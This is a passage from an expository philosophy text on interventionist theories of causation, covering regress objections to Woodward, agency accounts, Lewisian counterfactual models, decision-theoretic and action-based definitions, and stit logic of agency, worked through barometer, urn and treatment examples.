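2. By Woodward's definition of a cause, we must therefore show that some intervention on I₁ would change the reading. Suppose that the experimenter tosses a coin, I₂, to decide whether to push.
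3. To show that the coin toss is an intervention on the push, we must show that I₂ causes I₁.
4. That requires an intervention on the coin toss, I₃, which must cause I₂, and so on without end.

Condition 3 starts another regress. To show that the push has no separate route to storms, we must block its route through the reading and check that pushing then makes no difference to storms. To block that route, we must fix the reading with another intervention, which we must also show to be an intervention.

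Baumgartner agrees that we know from randomised trials that coin tosses make good interventions, but asks how an interventionist could justify this belief. If she applies the definitions to the coin, the regress starts again. If she relies on signs such as correlation and order in time, she needs a reason to think that they indicate causation in her sense. A jeweller can use a ring's price to judge whether it is gold because somebody could check the price against a chemical test. On Baumgartner's view, nobody has ever completed the corresponding test for causation, so there is nothing to check the signs against.

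An interventionist might instead assume that some variables are intervention variables, but the definitions don't determine which of these assumptions are true. Baumgartner gives an example with three variables I, Y and Z, which are all correlated with X and become independent of each other once we know X. Four graphs fit this pattern. X may cause the other three, or any one of the three may cause X while X causes the remaining two. If we assume that I is an intervention variable for X, only one graph is possible. Assuming the same of Y or of Z selects a different graph by equally valid reasoning.

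Baumgartner thinks the problem affects our knowledge of causes, not the analysis of the concepts. Others think it also affects the account of what the concepts mean. Clark Glymour wrote that the definition "could never be applied to determine direct causes ab initio", and concluded that it cannot give the meaning of "direct cause". Henk de Regt argued that Woodward's defence succeeds for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean.

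Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, reply on Woodward's behalf with an analogy. Suppose a law is a rule made by the legislature, and the legislature is whichever body the laws authorise to make laws. We could not use this definition to identify the first law, but it might still capture everything we mean by "law", unless we assume that a definition must give a way to recognise what it defines.

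The analogy seems to show that the definition is free of contradiction, but not that it is complete. Woodward's definition requires only that an intervention on the coin be possible, not that anyone perform it, so an endless series of possible interventions is no more absurd than an endless series of numbers. But two rival assemblies could each claim to be the legislature under laws of their own making, and the definition would not settle which one was right. The four graphs present the same difficulty. Gijsbers and de Bruin themselves say that Woodward's theory rules out some combinations of causal claims but leaves each individual claim open. Some causal facts therefore have to come from elsewhere.

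The harm to our knowledge also depends on assuming that signs of causation are worthless until somebody has checked them against the definition. The example of gold suggests that such signs can be useful before then. People could recognise gold long before chemists defined it, and the definition was accepted partly because it fitted most of the samples that people already called gold. If the concept of causation developed similarly, people did not need Woodward's conditions to make their earliest causal judgements.

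Strandin is more critical of the definition, which he considers viciously circular, but he thinks part of the theory is worth keeping. That part implies a sufficient condition for causation that he thinks is true and that helps explain why we learn more by manipulating things than by watching them. He proposes treating it as a theory of intervention, and treating "cause" as an idea we get from experience and can use without a definition.

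### Learning causes by acting

Gijsbers and de Bruin suggest that the concept of causation did develop in this way, starting from agency. They adopt von Wright's definition of a cause but apply it only to actions, and they offer it as an account of an early stage of the concept, not as an analysis of the concept adults have.

A person notices that apples fall when she kicks an apple tree, and that the sun tends to set when she yawns. At first she kicks trees only in the morning, when she is hungry, so she tries kicking them at other times of day and finds that the apples still fall. When she stifles a yawn, the sun sets anyway. She now has some reason to believe that kicking makes apples fall and that yawning doesn't make the sun set. She can learn this without a theory of experiments, as long as her behaviour is irregular enough to break old patterns.

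The method works because our whims rarely share a cause with the events that seem to result from them, though the world could have been otherwise. Gijsbers and de Bruin imagine a neuroscientist who monitors your brain for a state that makes you raise your hand five seconds later, and who uses it to time a beep for one second after your hand goes up. You would wrongly conclude that raising your hand causes the beep. Such arrangements are rare, so most beliefs people form this way are true.

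The simpler concept also avoids the placebo problem, though Gijsbers and de Bruin do not make the point. As long as the supposed cause is the action itself, it does not matter how the action produces the effect. The doctor who hands out pills does help her patients by doing so, and she is mistaken only when she credits the drug, which is not an action.

But people also need to reason about events that are not actions. Kicking the tree makes apples fall, and falling apples attract pigs, so kicking the tree is a way to attract pigs. The agency concept does not cover the link between falling apples and pigs, because nobody performs either event. Extending the concept to treat every correlation between events as causal would lead to constant mistakes, because events in nature often have a common cause, though our whims rarely share a cause with what follows them. We therefore have to look for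 changes that, like actions, are independent of their surroundings. Gijsbers and de Bruin argue that Woodward's conditions describe such changes. What people have learned by acting can then supply the causal knowledge that the conditions presuppose.

They support this account with studies of young children, which they arrange in four rough stages:

- **Perceiving sequences.** Six-month-old infants distinguish a shape that sets another moving on contact from one that does so after a delay or across a gap.
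- **Their own actions.** At around nine months, infants begin to connect what they do with what follows.
- **Other people's actions.** Ten-month-olds who had practised pulling a cane to get a toy understood another person doing so more readily than infants who had only watched.
- **Events that are not actions.** At 14 months, infants who had seen an adult switch on a light-box with his head used their own heads too, although their hands were free. They had apparently separated the means from the end. But two-year-olds who have learned that one event predicts another do not spontaneously produce the first to get the second. Children do this from about 37 months.

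The order fits the theory, but it does not show that each stage develops from the one before. The experiments used different tasks, and children may simply manage the easier ones earlier. Two-year-olds do intervene if a person starts the sequence, as the agency account predicts, but they also intervene if the objects touch each other or if an adult describes what is happening in causal language. Contact between objects has no obvious connection with agency, and it was already what mattered to the six-month-olds. Gijsbers and de Bruin claim only that the evidence makes their story plausible, which seems fair.

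Their account answers Baumgartner well, because it provides a source of causal beliefs that does not depend on the definition. But it brings the agent back by treating "doing" as primitive. They explicitly deny that "doing" means a mental state causing an event or an intervention in Woodward's sense. This prevents a new regress, but it also leaves them, like von Wright, unable to say what makes kicking a tree something one does and falling against it something that happens.

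### Replacing interventions with similar worlds

Another way to escape the circle is to define causes without interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* reports that Glynn wants to keep structural equations but considers the interventionist account of them objectionably circular. A recent proposal goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. On his theory, "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most like ours in which it is struck. Lewis allows such a world to contain a "small miracle", a slight local breach of the laws, and otherwise keeps as much as possible the same. The miracle plays much the same role as an intervention, but Lewis hoped to describe similarity between worlds without using causal terms.

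Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, make this precise. They represent a state of the world as a pair (C, V), where V specifies which basic facts hold and C is a "causal base", a set of rules that are all true given those facts. One state is at least as close to the actual state as a second state if it keeps every actual rule that the second keeps and changes no fact that the second leaves unchanged. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the causal base.

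Their main example is a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's throw causes the bottle to break because her rock arrives first, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. To suppose that Suzy decides to throw but does not, we must drop the rule linking her throw to her decision. In one of the closest states, we also drop the rule that Billy's rock hits if Suzy's misses, which preserves the fact that Billy's rock does not hit. The bottle survives in that state, so it *might* have survived if Suzy had not thrown. If we suppose instead that Billy does not throw, we need to drop only one rule and change one fact, and the bottle still breaks. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause and Billy's does not.

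Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that this approach gives the same answers as computer scientist Joseph Halpern's leading definition of actual causation, which relies on interventions. The proof covers claims that one particular fact caused another, in systems of equations without causal loops. It does not extend to Woodward's general claims about which variables affect which.

The definition no longer mentions interventions, but it now takes the causal base as a primitive, and the theory doesn't explain where the rules in that base come from. Each equation in the base belongs to a particular variable, as in Pearl's models, and this assignment determines which variables are exogenous.

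Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues give the example of a video game in which pressing the third key makes a character jump. At present nobody is pressing anything and the character is standing still. An intervention on the key would make the character jump, because interventions leave the other mechanisms intact. On the new account, the character only *might* jump if somebody pressed the key, since the closest states also include one in which the rule fails and the character stays still. To conclude that the character would jump, they have to suppose also that the rule connecting the key to the jump still holds, which is the requirement that made Pearl's setting intervention look circular.

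## Starting from a list of actions and asking which interventions they perform

Woodward's conditions are hard to check without already knowing a good deal about causes. Several authors therefore start with things people can do, such as recommending a treatment, turning a knob or dropping a ball into an urn, and then ask which variables, if any, each action intervenes on.

Many formal models don't ask which interventions an action performs. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent who is unsure which causal model is true and learns by acting. It defines an action as an intervention paired with a set of variables to observe, so the agent can be wrong about what will follow from her action but not about which variables it sets. One of its examples is a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. He presumably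 thought he was setting the reward for killing wild snakes, but he was setting the price of a snake's head. Anyone who starts from the action has to work out which of these descriptions is right.

### What stays the same whatever we do

In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter objected that Pearl treats an intervention on a single variable as a basic notion, although we need causal knowledge to recognise one. Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes a man happy, and we can give him a large sum of money and tell him that it is stolen. The gift is an intervention on his wealth alone if he does not care where money comes from, but otherwise it also affects his happiness directly.

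They start instead from three notions in Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory: acts, states of the world and consequences. In Savage's example, somebody making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. The state of the world is whether that egg is good or bad. The act and the state fix the consequence. For example, breaking a bad egg into the bowl ruins the other five. Often nobody can observe the state. A smoker deciding whether to quit is in one of four relevant states: he gets cancer whatever he does, he never gets it, he gets it only if he continues, or he gets it only if he quits. He cannot both quit and continue, so he will never know for certain which state he was in.

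A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state that the decision maker considers possible, it takes the same value whichever act she chooses. A variable can be responsive to a decision without being correlated with it. Somebody who bets on a fair coin has a one-half chance of winning whether she picks heads or tails. But winning is responsive to the bet, because however the coin lands, the other bet would have had the opposite result.

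*Limited unresponsiveness* adds a restriction. Let X[S, D] be the value that X takes in state S if the decision maker chooses act D. Then X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by Y if, for every possible state S and any two acts D₁ and D₂:

Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

In other words, if switching acts would not change Y, it would not change X either.

Heckerman and Shachter's main example is a physician who decides whether to recommend a treatment. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not recover. Each of the physician's two acts has four possible outcomes, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 states. Six of these states are enough to show how the definitions work.

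| State of the world | If she recommends it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Complier, helped | takes it, cured | does not take it, not cured |
| Complier, hurt | takes it, not cured | does not take it, cured |
| Defier, helped | does not take it, not cured | takes it, cured |
| Always takes it, cured | takes it, cured | takes it, cured |
| Never takes it, not cured | does not take it, not cured | does not take it, not cured |
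| Considered impossible | takes it, cured | takes it, not cured |

The physician rules out the state in the last row and three others like it. In all four, her recommendation would change whether the patient recovers without changing whether he takes the treatment.

Heckerman and Shachter then define causes relative to a decision. A set of variables C causes X with respect to a decision if, in every possible state, any two acts that give C the same values also give X the same value, and no smaller subset of C has this property. The cure is responsive to the recommendation, because a complier whom the treatment helps recovers only if the physician recommends it. But in each of the 12 remaining states, a patient who makes the same choice under both acts also has the same outcome. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation. If a recommendation could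 itself cheer a patient into recovering, the last row would become possible again, and taking the treatment would no longer count as a cause for this decision, even if the drug also helped some patients.

A decision is a *direct intervention* on X if X is responsive to it and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. The recommendation is a direct intervention on taking the treatment, which follows from the table alone. Paying the patient a small sum to take the treatment would also be one. A large sum might not be, because he could spend it on better health care and recover for that reason.

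Heckerman and Shachter consider it an advantage that every causal claim is relative to a list of decisions. Somebody might believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would alter the risk of breast cancer but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Gender would then be a cause of breast cancer only with respect to the first decision. Heckerman and Shachter think it would make no sense to call gender a cause without specifying the decision.

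But if the list is too short, a symptom can count as a cause. Suppose the only decision in the barometer model is whether to run a machine that lowers the air pressure over the whole district. On days when the pressure would have been low anyway, the machine changes nothing. On all other days it changes the pressure and therefore the reading, because even a barometer that misreads the pressure shows its opposite. So whenever the reading would be the same with the machine on or off, the weather would be the same too, and the reading counts as a cause of storms. To avoid this, we have to add a decision to hold the needle at "low", which keeps the reading fixed while the machine still affects storms.

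Heckerman and Shachter describe a similar case, in which matching a coin and winning a bet on it cause each other. They say any uncertainty about the link would remove the symmetry, but the barometer's errors make its link to the pressure uncertain, and the problem remains. They also allow decisions that nobody can carry out, such as a therapy that changes a patient's genes, so that they can say genes affect recovery. This makes the list long enough, but it now includes actions nobody can take, and we seem to need causal knowledge to decide what to add.

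Heckerman and Shachter presuppose an agent. They say that nothing can cause a decision, because it is under the decision maker's control, and they consider only the states that she believes possible. Their definitions would still work if we removed her and treated "recommends it" and "does not" as mere column headings, but one of their theorems could fail. They prove that a variable that is unresponsive to a decision is also statistically independent of it. For a bystander, the experimenter who sets the barometer to match the air pressure is a counterexample, since her push does not affect the pressure but does reveal it. The theorem requires that the choice carry no information about the state of the world, which is close to Menzies and Price's assumption that a free choice has no history.

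### Actions that change one mechanism at a time

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, keep the list of actions but do without the decision maker. They imagine a box with a row of dials and a knob for each dial, and ask whether the third knob intervenes on the quantity that the third dial shows. We could open the box and trace the wires, but tracing a wire from a knob to a voltage is the same kind of causal inquiry as tracing the wires between voltages. We also can't do this for a quantity such as gross national product, which has no wires to trace.

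They therefore take a set of *elementary actions* as given and use it to define the direction of causation. X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

- It changes the distribution of X but not the distribution of Y given X.
- It changes the distribution of Y given X but not the distribution of X.

With more variables, a causal graph is correct if each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable, where a variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. Many researchers consider the ability of mechanisms to change separately a fact about causal systems, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia use it to define causal structure.

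One of their toy cases uses exact numbers instead of distributions. Suppose an urn holds 10 blue balls and 10 red ones, and the rules of a game allow four actions:

- Replace a red ball with a blue one, leaving 11 blue and 9 red.
- Replace a blue ball with a red one, leaving 9 blue and 11 red.
- Add a red ball, leaving 10 blue and 11 red.
- Remove a red ball, leaving 10 blue and 9 red.

The two replacements change the number of blue balls but preserve the rule that red = 20 − blue. Adding or removing a red ball does not change the number of blue balls, but it changes the rule to red = 21 − blue or red = 19 − blue. The number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls, but not the reverse, because adding a red ball changes the number of red balls and also breaks the rule.

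This result is odd because, if the balls stood for molecules, red would be the raw material and blue the product, yet the product would be the cause. A replacement also involves both colours equally, so it counts as an intervention on blue only because of the other actions on the list. If the game let players add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, red would be the cause instead. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept this dependence and think it is unavoidable where nobody can settle the matter by inspecting the hardware.

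They argue that the dependence is reasonable in more familiar cases. A customer puts money into a cigarette machine before a packet comes out, so for each purchase the money causes the sale. But persuading some smokers to stay away lowers both the number of packets sold in a day and the day's takings, while a slight change in price affects only the takings, so with respect to these actions, sales cause takings.

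This approach therefore depends on what makes an action elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia's best answer is that an elementary action does not require separate changes to be matched to each other. In their example, a child places a ball somewhere on a sloping track and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child will tend to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers does the reverse. To change the distribution of speeds without changing what can be inferred about the starting position from a given speed, someone would have to alter both the child's behaviour and the barriers, and match the two changes, so this action is not elementary.

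The answer is convincing for the track but less so for the urn. A player using her bare hands would need two actions to replace a red ball with a blue one, taking the red ball out and then putting the blue one in. If we list those actions and their opposites as elementary, we can change the number of balls of either colour without changing the other, so neither number causes the other. Janzing and Garrido Mejia say that where the complexity of actions comes from is beyond the scope of their paper. They suggest that physics may help, since research on quantum computing already studies which physical operations are simple.

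Janzing and Garrido Mejia do prove that an action that changes one mechanism still changes at most one after we drop some variables from the graph, as long as none of the dropped variables is a common cause of two that remain. Suppose the air pressure moves the needle and somebody copies the reading into a logbook. Pushing the needle changes only the needle's mechanism. If we drop the needle from the graph, the same push changes only the mechanism that links the pressure to the logbook. Janzing and Garrido Mejia want this result because they think that the boundary between a system and whoever acts on it is arbitrary, and that a theory of causation should let us move it.

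The definition does not presuppose an agent. In one version of the urn game, coin tosses decide which actions happen. The definition also does not rely on intentions. If a person exercises for an hour more each day and works for an hour less, one might try to decide which variable she intervened on by asking which change she intended, but people do not always understand their own motives.

Still, a list of actions usually reflects what somebody can do. Suppose that X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂, but we describe the system only by X, the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y, the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will find that X influences Y, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will find that Y influences X. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even the direction of causation is not a property of the system alone.

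### Writing the actions into the graph

The statistician Philip Dawid represents actions with a *regime indicator*, a variable whose values are the circumstances under which we might observe a system. In the barometer model, we can add a variable F with the values "idle", "low" and "high", and an arrow from F to the reading. When F is "idle", the needle follows its ordinary equation. When F is "low" or "high", something holds the needle in that position. Unlike the earlier variable H, which represented the hand, F has neither an equation nor a probability, and every probability in the model is conditional on a value of F.

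Missing arrows now represent assumptions about how the regimes compare. There is no arrow from F to the pressure or to storms, so storms are equally common in all three regimes. The difference between seeing a low reading and setting one is now the difference between low-reading days when F is "idle" and days when F is "low". If the indicator were for the pressure instead, there would be no such difference. When the distribution of an outcome given some variable is the same in every regime, we can use records of undisturbed days to predict what would happen if someone set that variable.

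Pearl sometimes draws similar variables for interventions, but, as Heckerman and Shachter describe them, each affects other variables only through its target. A regime indicator can have arrows to several variables, so it can also represent an action with side effects. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use a switch of this kind to prove their result about dropping variables. Some methods for identifying agents go further and treat the mechanisms themselves as variables.

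F does not have to represent anyone's choice, since rust can hold the needle at "low" just as a finger can. But someone has to sort the days into regimes and decide whether days with rust and days with a finger belong together. The graph contains the results of these decisions but not the reasons for them. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that Dawid calls it a strong assumption that a causal graph of a given system exists at all. They ask what this assumption means, and begin their answer by separating actions from interventions.

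### Sofia and Omar

In Jørgensen and colleagues' framework, an action is something that happens in the world and gives the measured variables a certain distribution. The list of actions includes leaving the system alone. Their models are causal Bayesian networks, which give each variable a probability distribution given its direct causes. An intervention changes a model by replacing one or more of these distributions. An *interpretation* assigns to each action the interventions it performs, which may be none or several. A model is valid under an interpretation if each action produces the distribution that the model predicts for every intervention assigned to that action.

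They explain why the interpretation matters with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both have a mean of 0. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that no hidden factor affects both, but he does not know which one causes the other. If N(m, v) stands for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, two models fit his data perfectly:

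- A causes B. A follows N(0, 1), and B equals A plus independent noise with a variance of 1.
- B causes A. B follows N(0, 2), and A equals half of B plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5.

If somebody set B to 5, A would still follow N(0, 1) in the model where A causes B, but it would follow N(2.5, 0.5) in the model where B causes A.

Omar's friend Sofia is certain that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will not change. On his first attempt, B ends up with a mean of 0 and a variance of 7, so she asks him to try again. Next, he does something that makes B exactly 5 but also makes A exactly 1. Sofia says he has intervened on A as well. Finally, he does something that makes B exactly 5 and leaves A at N(0, 1), and she says her prediction has come true.

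If someone who believed that B causes A had been giving the instructions instead, she would have rejected the attempt that satisfied Sofia. She would have expected A to move to N(2.5, 0.5). Since it did not, she would have concluded that Omar had interfered with A and would have told him to keep trying until A followed that distribution.

Jørgensen and colleagues consider two ways to understand Sofia's prediction. If she means that A will follow N(0, 1) however Omar makes B equal to 5, she is wrong, because one of his attempts made A equal to 1. If she means only actions that make B equal to 5 without changing the distribution of A, her prediction is true by definition, even if B causes A.

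Sofia is using what is called a circular interpretation. An action counts as a given intervention if and only if it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention. If it produces any other distribution, it counts as a different intervention or none at all. Every model that fits the observational data is then valid, and no experiment can refute it. This is the opposite of the problem that worried Baumgartner, who thought we could never show that an action is an intervention, because Sofia's rule makes this too easy to show.

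### Why reasonable requirements lead to the circle

We might hope to avoid the circle by saying in advance what a good interpretation should be like. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that all sound sensible:

1. If an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
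3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions we are considering.
4. If an action creates statistical dependencies that the graph does not allow, it does not count as an intervention.

They also assume that an action counts as setting B to 5 only if it makes B equal to 5. They then prove that any interpretation meeting all four requirements is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables.

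Omar's attempts show how the proof works. Suppose an interpretation meets the four requirements and counts the attempt that made A equal to 1 and B equal to 5 as setting B to 5. Sofia's model also allows an intervention that sets A to 1 and B to 5, and we can add it to the list of interventions. The attempt produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for this joint intervention, so it counts as the joint intervention. It must also still count as setting B to 5, because adding an intervention to the list cannot change how we have already classified an action. But the model predicts different distributions for the two interventions, and no action may count as both. The attempt therefore cannot count as setting B to 5.

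The same reasoning applies to any other action that does not produce the predicted distribution. If the action's result fits the graph, some intervention reproduces that result exactly, although that intervention may have to change every variable at once. If the result does not fit the graph, the action fails the fourth requirement and is not an intervention.

### Escaping the circle, at a price

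To make a causal model refutable, we have to give up at least one requirement. One option is to give up the first and recognise only interventions that disconnect the variables they change from their usual causes. An action then no longer counts as a complicated adjustment to a mechanism merely because it produces the same distribution. But the attempt that satisfied Sofia does not settle her question under this interpretation, because someone who thinks that B causes A can still say that Omar disconnected A from B and set both.

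A different experiment does settle whether A causes B or B causes A. Suppose that A causes B, and that Omar raises the mean of A by 1, so that the mean of B also rises by 1. A still varies with B, so someone who thinks that B causes A cannot say that Omar cut A off from B. She has to count his action as an intervention on B, and her model then predicts that the mean of A will rise by only 0.5. The drawback of this interpretation is that some messy actions will refute an accurate model. This can happen when an action cuts one variable off from its causes and merely alters how another variable depends on its own causes.

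Another option is to give up the second requirement and let one action count as several interventions. Roughly, any action that makes B equal to 5 then counts as setting B to 5, whatever else it does. The attempt that satisfied Sofia now refutes the model in which B causes A, as most people would expect. But the attempt that made A equal to 1 refutes both models, including the true one.

In an extreme case, this interpretation favours the wrong causal direction. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a system in which Z₁ causes Z₂ but every available action affects both. The side effects happen to match the predictions of a model in which Z₂ causes Z₁, so that model passes every test and the model with the arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ fails.

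This second interpretation resembles Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition, which also allows each action to change only one mechanism. Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition requires at least one action for every variable. Suppose a third factor affects both a treatment and its outcome, and we can change only how doctors assign the treatment. The definition would rule out the graph of these relationships, even though the graph correctly predicts the effect of every action we can take.

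Either interpretation can show that a variable is badly chosen. In a simplified model of heart disease, each extra unit of low-density lipoprotein raises a disease score by 2, and each extra unit of high-density lipoprotein lowers it by 1. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two. In the observational data, the expected score is half a point higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol. But if someone raises only low-density lipoprotein by one unit, total cholesterol rises by 1 and the score rises by 2 instead of half a point, which refutes the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. Under the circular interpretation, defenders of that model could reply that the action was an intervention on both total cholesterol and heart disease. When one action may count as several interventions, the model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol fails too, so neither direction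 gives a valid causal model of these two variables.

Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a rule that only the simplest action that sets a variable counts as an intervention on it. Suppose we pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week so that we can learn how this affects the heart. If the participants also start exercising hard to protect their health, the study will not answer our question. We cannot ask them to keep everything else the same, because smoking inevitably changes other things, such as how many breaks they take, and because we want to measure any change in their hearts. But under this rule, smoking while taking up exercise would not count as an intervention on smoking, because it is not the simplest way to smoke.

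This requires a measure of simplicity, and the result depends on which one we choose. In another of their examples, a player can move to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the three positions on the left win, so a player who chooses among the six at random wins two thirds of the time when she ends up on the left. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific, picking one of the three positions at random, then going left causes a two-thirds chance of winning. If the simplest way is the shortest walk, the player always ends up at the nearest position on the left, which loses. We cannot measure simplicity by counting how many variables an action changes in the model, because that would make the definition circular again.

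Giving up either of the other two requirements helps less. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an interpretation that violates only the third, but they do not expect it to be useful. If we give up only the fourth, we can refute graphs that lack an arrow between some pair of variables, but not Sofia's model or its rival, because each has only two variables and an arrow between them.

Scientists do manage to test causal models, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that experimental protocols and shared conventions restrict what counts as performing an intervention. They doubt that these conventions cover every case, such as when a language model proposes an experiment and a human scientist carries it out. Artificial neural networks are an unusual case where the circular interpretation is harmless, because their designers already know which units affect which. In other cases, a failed prediction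 alone does not show whether the model or the interpretation is wrong.

In this framework, an action is only a label for a distribution. Omar "did something", but the framework does not represent what he did or why. Rust could also be on the list of actions, and so could the sleeper's arm. If the arm affects the barometer just as the experimenter's push does, only an interpretation that considers the simplicity of actions could treat the two differently. The four requirements also do not determine how to classify an action that changes nothing. Suppose somebody decides every morning to hold the needle exactly where it would have come to rest anyway. She has acted, but the readings and the weather have the same distribution as if she had not.

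## The agent as a player with choices in a larger model

A model can represent an act that changes nothing, such as holding the needle where it would have come to rest anyway, by including the agent from the start as a participant who could have done something else. An action is then a choice among options already in the model, so representing it doesn't require replacing an equation from outside.

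### Choosing among histories

The philosophical version of this idea is the logic of "seeing to it that", or "stit" for short. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces it to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or making it not so. Belnap treats "Ann sees to it that" as an operator that turns any sentence into a sentence about what Ann does, whereas many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, treated actions as a kind of event. He developed the theory at length with Michael Perloff and Ming Xu in *Facing the Future* (2001), to which John Horty contributed.

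The theory starts with a tree of moments that branches towards the future, because more than one thing may happen next, but never towards the past, because what has happened is settled. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, which represents one course the world might take.

Belnap then adds agents and their choices by postulate, remarking that "one cannot get something for nothing". At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories passing through that moment into separate cells. Choosing rules out every history outside one cell, but the agent does not control which history within that cell comes about. An agent may have only one cell, and so no real choice. Belnap suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and says that we certainly are when asleep.

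Two rules restrict the choices:

- **No choice between undivided histories.** If two histories stay together for some time after the present moment, no agent can now choose one and exclude the other. Suppose somebody will toss a coin at noon tomorrow, and the history with heads and the history with tails are identical until then. Nobody can choose heads today.
- **Independence of agents.** Any combination of choices that different agents have at the same moment must leave at least one history. Two people therefore can't both have the choice of sitting down in the last empty chair. At most, each can choose to try.

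The independence rule resembles the requirement that an experimenter's interventions be independent of background factors, but it is weaker. Two people who nearly always choose alike can satisfy it, as long as every combination of their choices is possible.

The theory takes some causal facts as given and uses them to describe agency, although neither rule uses the word "cause". As Stefan Wolfl explains in his review of *Facing the Future*, the order of moments in the tree represents which are causally earlier, and the histories through a moment are those causally possible at that moment.

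### What it takes to see to something

The operator that matters most here is the deliberative stit, which Horty and Belnap studied in *The deliberative stit* (1995). Belnap credits an earlier version to Franz von Kutschera. Suppose that agent i makes a choice at moment m, and that the world follows history h. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) gives a truth condition with two clauses. At m on h, agent i deliberatively sees to it that φ if and only if:

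1. φ is true at m on every history in the cell of i's choices that contains h.
2. φ is false at m on at least one history that passes through m.

The sentence φ is usually about the future, such as "the needle will be low". The first clause requires the agent's choice to guarantee φ, and the second requires that φ was not already settled. Without the second clause, anyone who made any choice would count as seeing to it that two and two make four. The clause also blocks some inferences that look valid. In Belnap's example, someone sees to it that an injured man is bandaged. It follows that there is an injured man, but not that she saw to it that there was one.

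What an agent sees to depends on options she does not take. An example is the person who holds the needle where it would have rested anyway. Suppose she can hold it low, hold it high or leave it alone, and that it will certainly be low if she leaves it alone. If she holds it low, she sees to it that the needle is low, because her choice guarantees a low reading and in some histories she holds it high. Now suppose she can't hold it high, perhaps because a peg blocks the way. The needle is then low in all the remaining histories, so she no longer sees to it that the needle is low, although her hand does exactly what it did before. She only sees to it that her hand is on the needle.

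Seeing to something is different from causing it. Somebody who lowers the air pressure makes a storm more likely, but she doesn't see to it that there is a storm, even if one follows, because her choice left open a history without one. Seeing to something also doesn't imply that one could have seen to its opposite. Suppose the weather is still open, and she can only push the needle to "low" or leave it alone. By pushing, she sees to it that the needle is low, but she couldn't have guaranteed that it would be high. Belnap uses a case with this structure to make the same point.

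Wolfl objects that the theory does not separate what an agent does from what she brings about by doing it, a distinction similar to von Wright's between an act's result and its consequences. If pushing the needle down makes it certain that somebody will cancel a picnic, and this would not be certain otherwise, then under the theory she sees to the cancellation in the same sense as she sees to the needle being low.

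Some things people do also have no single moment of choice. Belnap imagines a runner who finishes a mile in ten minutes but could have dropped out at many points along the way, with no last chance to do so. None of her choices guaranteed that she would finish. Belnap analyses this case with the "achievement" stit, which traces an outcome back to an earlier choice that secured it. He has to extend the definition so that a chain of choices can secure the outcome together.

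### Two people and a logbook

Suppose the needle is at "high" and will stay there unless Ann pushes it to "low". At the same moment, in another room, Ben writes either "low" or "high" in the logbook. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) uses models with just one moment of choice, which is enough for this case.

| | Ben writes "low" | Ben writes "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pushes the needle | Needle low, entry correct | Needle low, entry wrong |
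| Ann leaves it alone | Needle high, entry wrong | Needle high, entry correct |

Ann's choices are the rows and Ben's are the columns. Each box contains two histories, one with a storm later that day and one without, so there are eight histories in all. Each of Ann's choices can occur with each of Ben's, as independence requires.

Suppose Ann pushes and Ben writes "low". Ann sees to it that the needle is low, because it is low throughout the top row and high in the bottom row. Ben does not, because his column includes a box with a high needle. Similarly, Ben sees to it that the entry is "low" and Ann does not.

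Neither Ann nor Ben alone sees to it that the entry is correct, since Ann's row and Ben's column each contain a box where it is wrong, but together they do. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) gives the truth condition for groups, under which an outcome must hold on every history that the group's choices leave open. Ann's row and Ben's column leave only the top left box, where the entry is correct on both histories. The entry is wrong in two other boxes, so its correctness was not already settled. Even together, they don't see to it that there is a storm.

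On the same definition, Ann and Ben together see to it that the needle is low, even though Ben contributes nothing. To pick out what they can achieve only together, we must add the condition that neither sees to it alone. Two agents can also each see to the same outcome individually. Ann and Ben each see to it that at least one of the needle and the logbook reads "low", because either choice alone would have been enough.

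If Ann had left the needle alone, she would have refrained from pushing it. Belnap analyses refraining as seeing to it that one does not see to something. If Ann had been asleep, with only one cell, she would not have seen to it that the needle was low either, but she would not have refrained from anything.

### Nature as a player

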